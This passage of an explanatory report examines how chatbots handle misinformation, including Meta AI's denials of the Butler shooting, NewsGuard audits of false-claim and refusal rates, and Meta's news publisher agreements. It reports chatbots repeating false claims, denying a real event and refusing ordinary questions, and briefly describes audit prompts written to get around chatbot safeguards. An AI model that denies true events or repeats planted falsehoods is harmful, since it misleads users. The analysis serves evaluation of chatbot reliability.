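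A block also needs testing while it is in force, with questions worded in ways its designers did not have in mind. For Butler, those would have included:

- a plain request for information
- a sceptical question, such as whether the shooting was fictional
- a complaint that the assistant had discussed Harris but not Trump
- a question that leaves out Trump's name, or misspells it
- a question in another language
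- a follow-up several messages into a conversation on another subject

The second and third resemble the questions that produced the two known denials, so even a short test might have revealed the gap.

If a block fails at random on 2 per cent of questions, a tester who asks 50 questions has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no failures. With 150 questions, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Testers should also repeat each question, because the answer can change. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Gemini's repeated answers differed 17 per cent of the time on whether they supported a false claim, compared with 3 to 4 per cent for the other three chatbots.

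### What NewsGuard's audits measured

NewsGuard has the longest public record of what happened as chatbots stopped refusing to answer. In each audit, its staff choose ten false claims spreading online and ask every chatbot about each one in three ways. *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* (Desmarais, 2025) describes these as a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious question that tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

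NewsGuard's *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024) appeared a month after Meta AI's replies about the Butler shooting. Ten chatbots, including Meta AI, repeated false claims in 18 per cent of responses and gave no answer in 31 per cent. A year later, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), they always answered, but repeated false claims in 35 per cent of responses. NewsGuard called this a "structural tradeoff" and blamed live search for exposing the chatbots to unreliable websites.

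The doubling of false answers is real but easy to misread, because correct answers also rose, from 51 to 65 per cent. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledged in its press release that the share of replies that were false or missing had fallen from 49 to 35 per cent. Refusals fell by 31 points, of which 17 went to false answers and 14 to correct ones.

Part of the increase also comes from answering more questions. In August 2024 the chatbots answered 69 per cent of the time, and about 26 per cent of those answers were false. If they had answered every question at the same error rate, the false share would have been 26 per cent. The remaining 9 points must have other causes, such as worse sources, harder claims or questions that the chatbots had been right to avoid.

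The trade-off looks less inevitable in light of two NewsGuard audits in between, *September 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024) and *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Corrected the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
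| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

By July 2025 refusals had nearly disappeared, but false answers were only 2 points higher than a year earlier. Almost all the increase came in the following month. Chatbots are unlikely to have become so much worse in a few weeks, so the choice of claims probably accounts for much of the jump. Each claim makes up a tenth of an audit, so two or three unusually convincing hoaxes can change the total substantially.

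NewsGuard's explanation also fits Perplexity poorly. Perplexity already relied on live search in August 2024, when it corrected every false claim in the audit. A year later it repeated nearly half of the false claims in that year's audit. Adding search cannot explain this decline, though the websites Perplexity found could have become worse.

Meta AI repeated false claims in 40 per cent of its answers in August 2025, the same share as ChatGPT. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* lists scores from 10 per cent for Claude to almost 57 per cent for Inflection's Pi. It also reports that Meta AI was among six chatbots that repeated an invented quotation from a Moldovan politician. A caption lists Meta among the chatbots whose accuracy had fallen sharply since August 2024, but does not give its earlier score. The test used ten claims with three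 prompts each, so Meta AI repeated false claims in 12 of 30 answers. Chance alone would typically move such a figure by about 9 percentage points, so Meta AI was not clearly worse than the average of 35 per cent.

The sharpest published criticism concerns a different NewsGuard report, from March 2025, which found that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's claims in 33 per cent of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* objects that NewsGuard did not release its full prompts or scoring rules, used obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, and counted answers even when they flagged the claim as disinformation. The paper's own test found support for false claims in only 5 per cent of answers, but it used partly different questions and only four chatbots, so the two figures do not directly contradict each other. The objection to hostile prompts also applies to the August audits, because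 a third of their questions are written to imitate someone trying to produce propaganda. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in showing that AI companies need a safeguard, because it supplies them with data for that purpose.

A more basic limitation is that these audits test only false claims, so they can't show whether a chatbot would deny a real event such as the Butler shooting. A chatbot that denied every surprising event would get a perfect score. The audits reward answers like ChatGPT's reply that the reports of an attack on Trump were misinformation. To measure both how often a chatbot accepts false claims and how often it denies true ones, an auditor would have to include true events from the same week that sound just as unlikely.

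Some of the refusals that chatbots stopped giving were not worth keeping. NewsGuard itself wrote that refusing had "created the illusion of safety but left users in the dark", and Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that web access and fewer refusals had made chatbots more accurate on some prompts.

Later results are somewhat better. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reported a false share of just over 28 per cent for eleven chatbots, again including Meta AI. NewsGuard tested the same eleven in May but gave no overall figure in its public announcement. In NPR's experiment that summer, chatbots corrected false stories about three-quarters of the time. Google objected that the questions were rare in normal use and that many "failed" answers had offered useful context and links. DuckDuckGo made a similar objection and said it fixed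 answers that users flagged.

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert who commented on the experiment for NPR, usually gets a better answer by asking the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again. A company could build that second check into its assistant for questions about recent events, though users would wait longer for answers.

### Meta's agreements with news publishers

Meta has also tried to improve what its assistant finds. A 2024 agreement with Reuters let Meta AI use Reuters reporting to answer news questions, and from late 2025 Meta added several other publishers.

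Such agreements could help with the rabies problem, because an assistant that prioritizes a news agency is less likely to rely on a planted story. They do less to prevent the error that Meta AI probably made about Butler, because the articles do not help if the assistant does not search for them.

The Reuters agreement was already in place when Meta AI named the wrong president in January 2025, and when it repeated false claims in 40 per cent of NewsGuard's test answers that August. Meta AI might still have done worse without it, and many of the hoaxes NewsGuard tested were on subjects that Reuters may never have covered. The newer agreements came after both results, and NewsGuard's 2026 announcements give no separate score for Meta AI.

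Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a study of other chatbots, is the nearest evidence and supports the idea that better sources improve answers. But it tested the chatbots only on claims that PolitiFact had checked, most of them older than the test, so the benefit may be smaller for breaking news. The sources the chatbots cited leaned left overall, although NewsGuard rated nearly 99 per cent of them generally credible. Meta could therefore face accusations of bias again over its choice of publishers, even if they are all accurate.

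Meta could measure how the publishers' articles affect its assistant's answers by asking the assistant the same questions about the day's news with and without access to them. As of early October 2026, no such comparison was publicly known.
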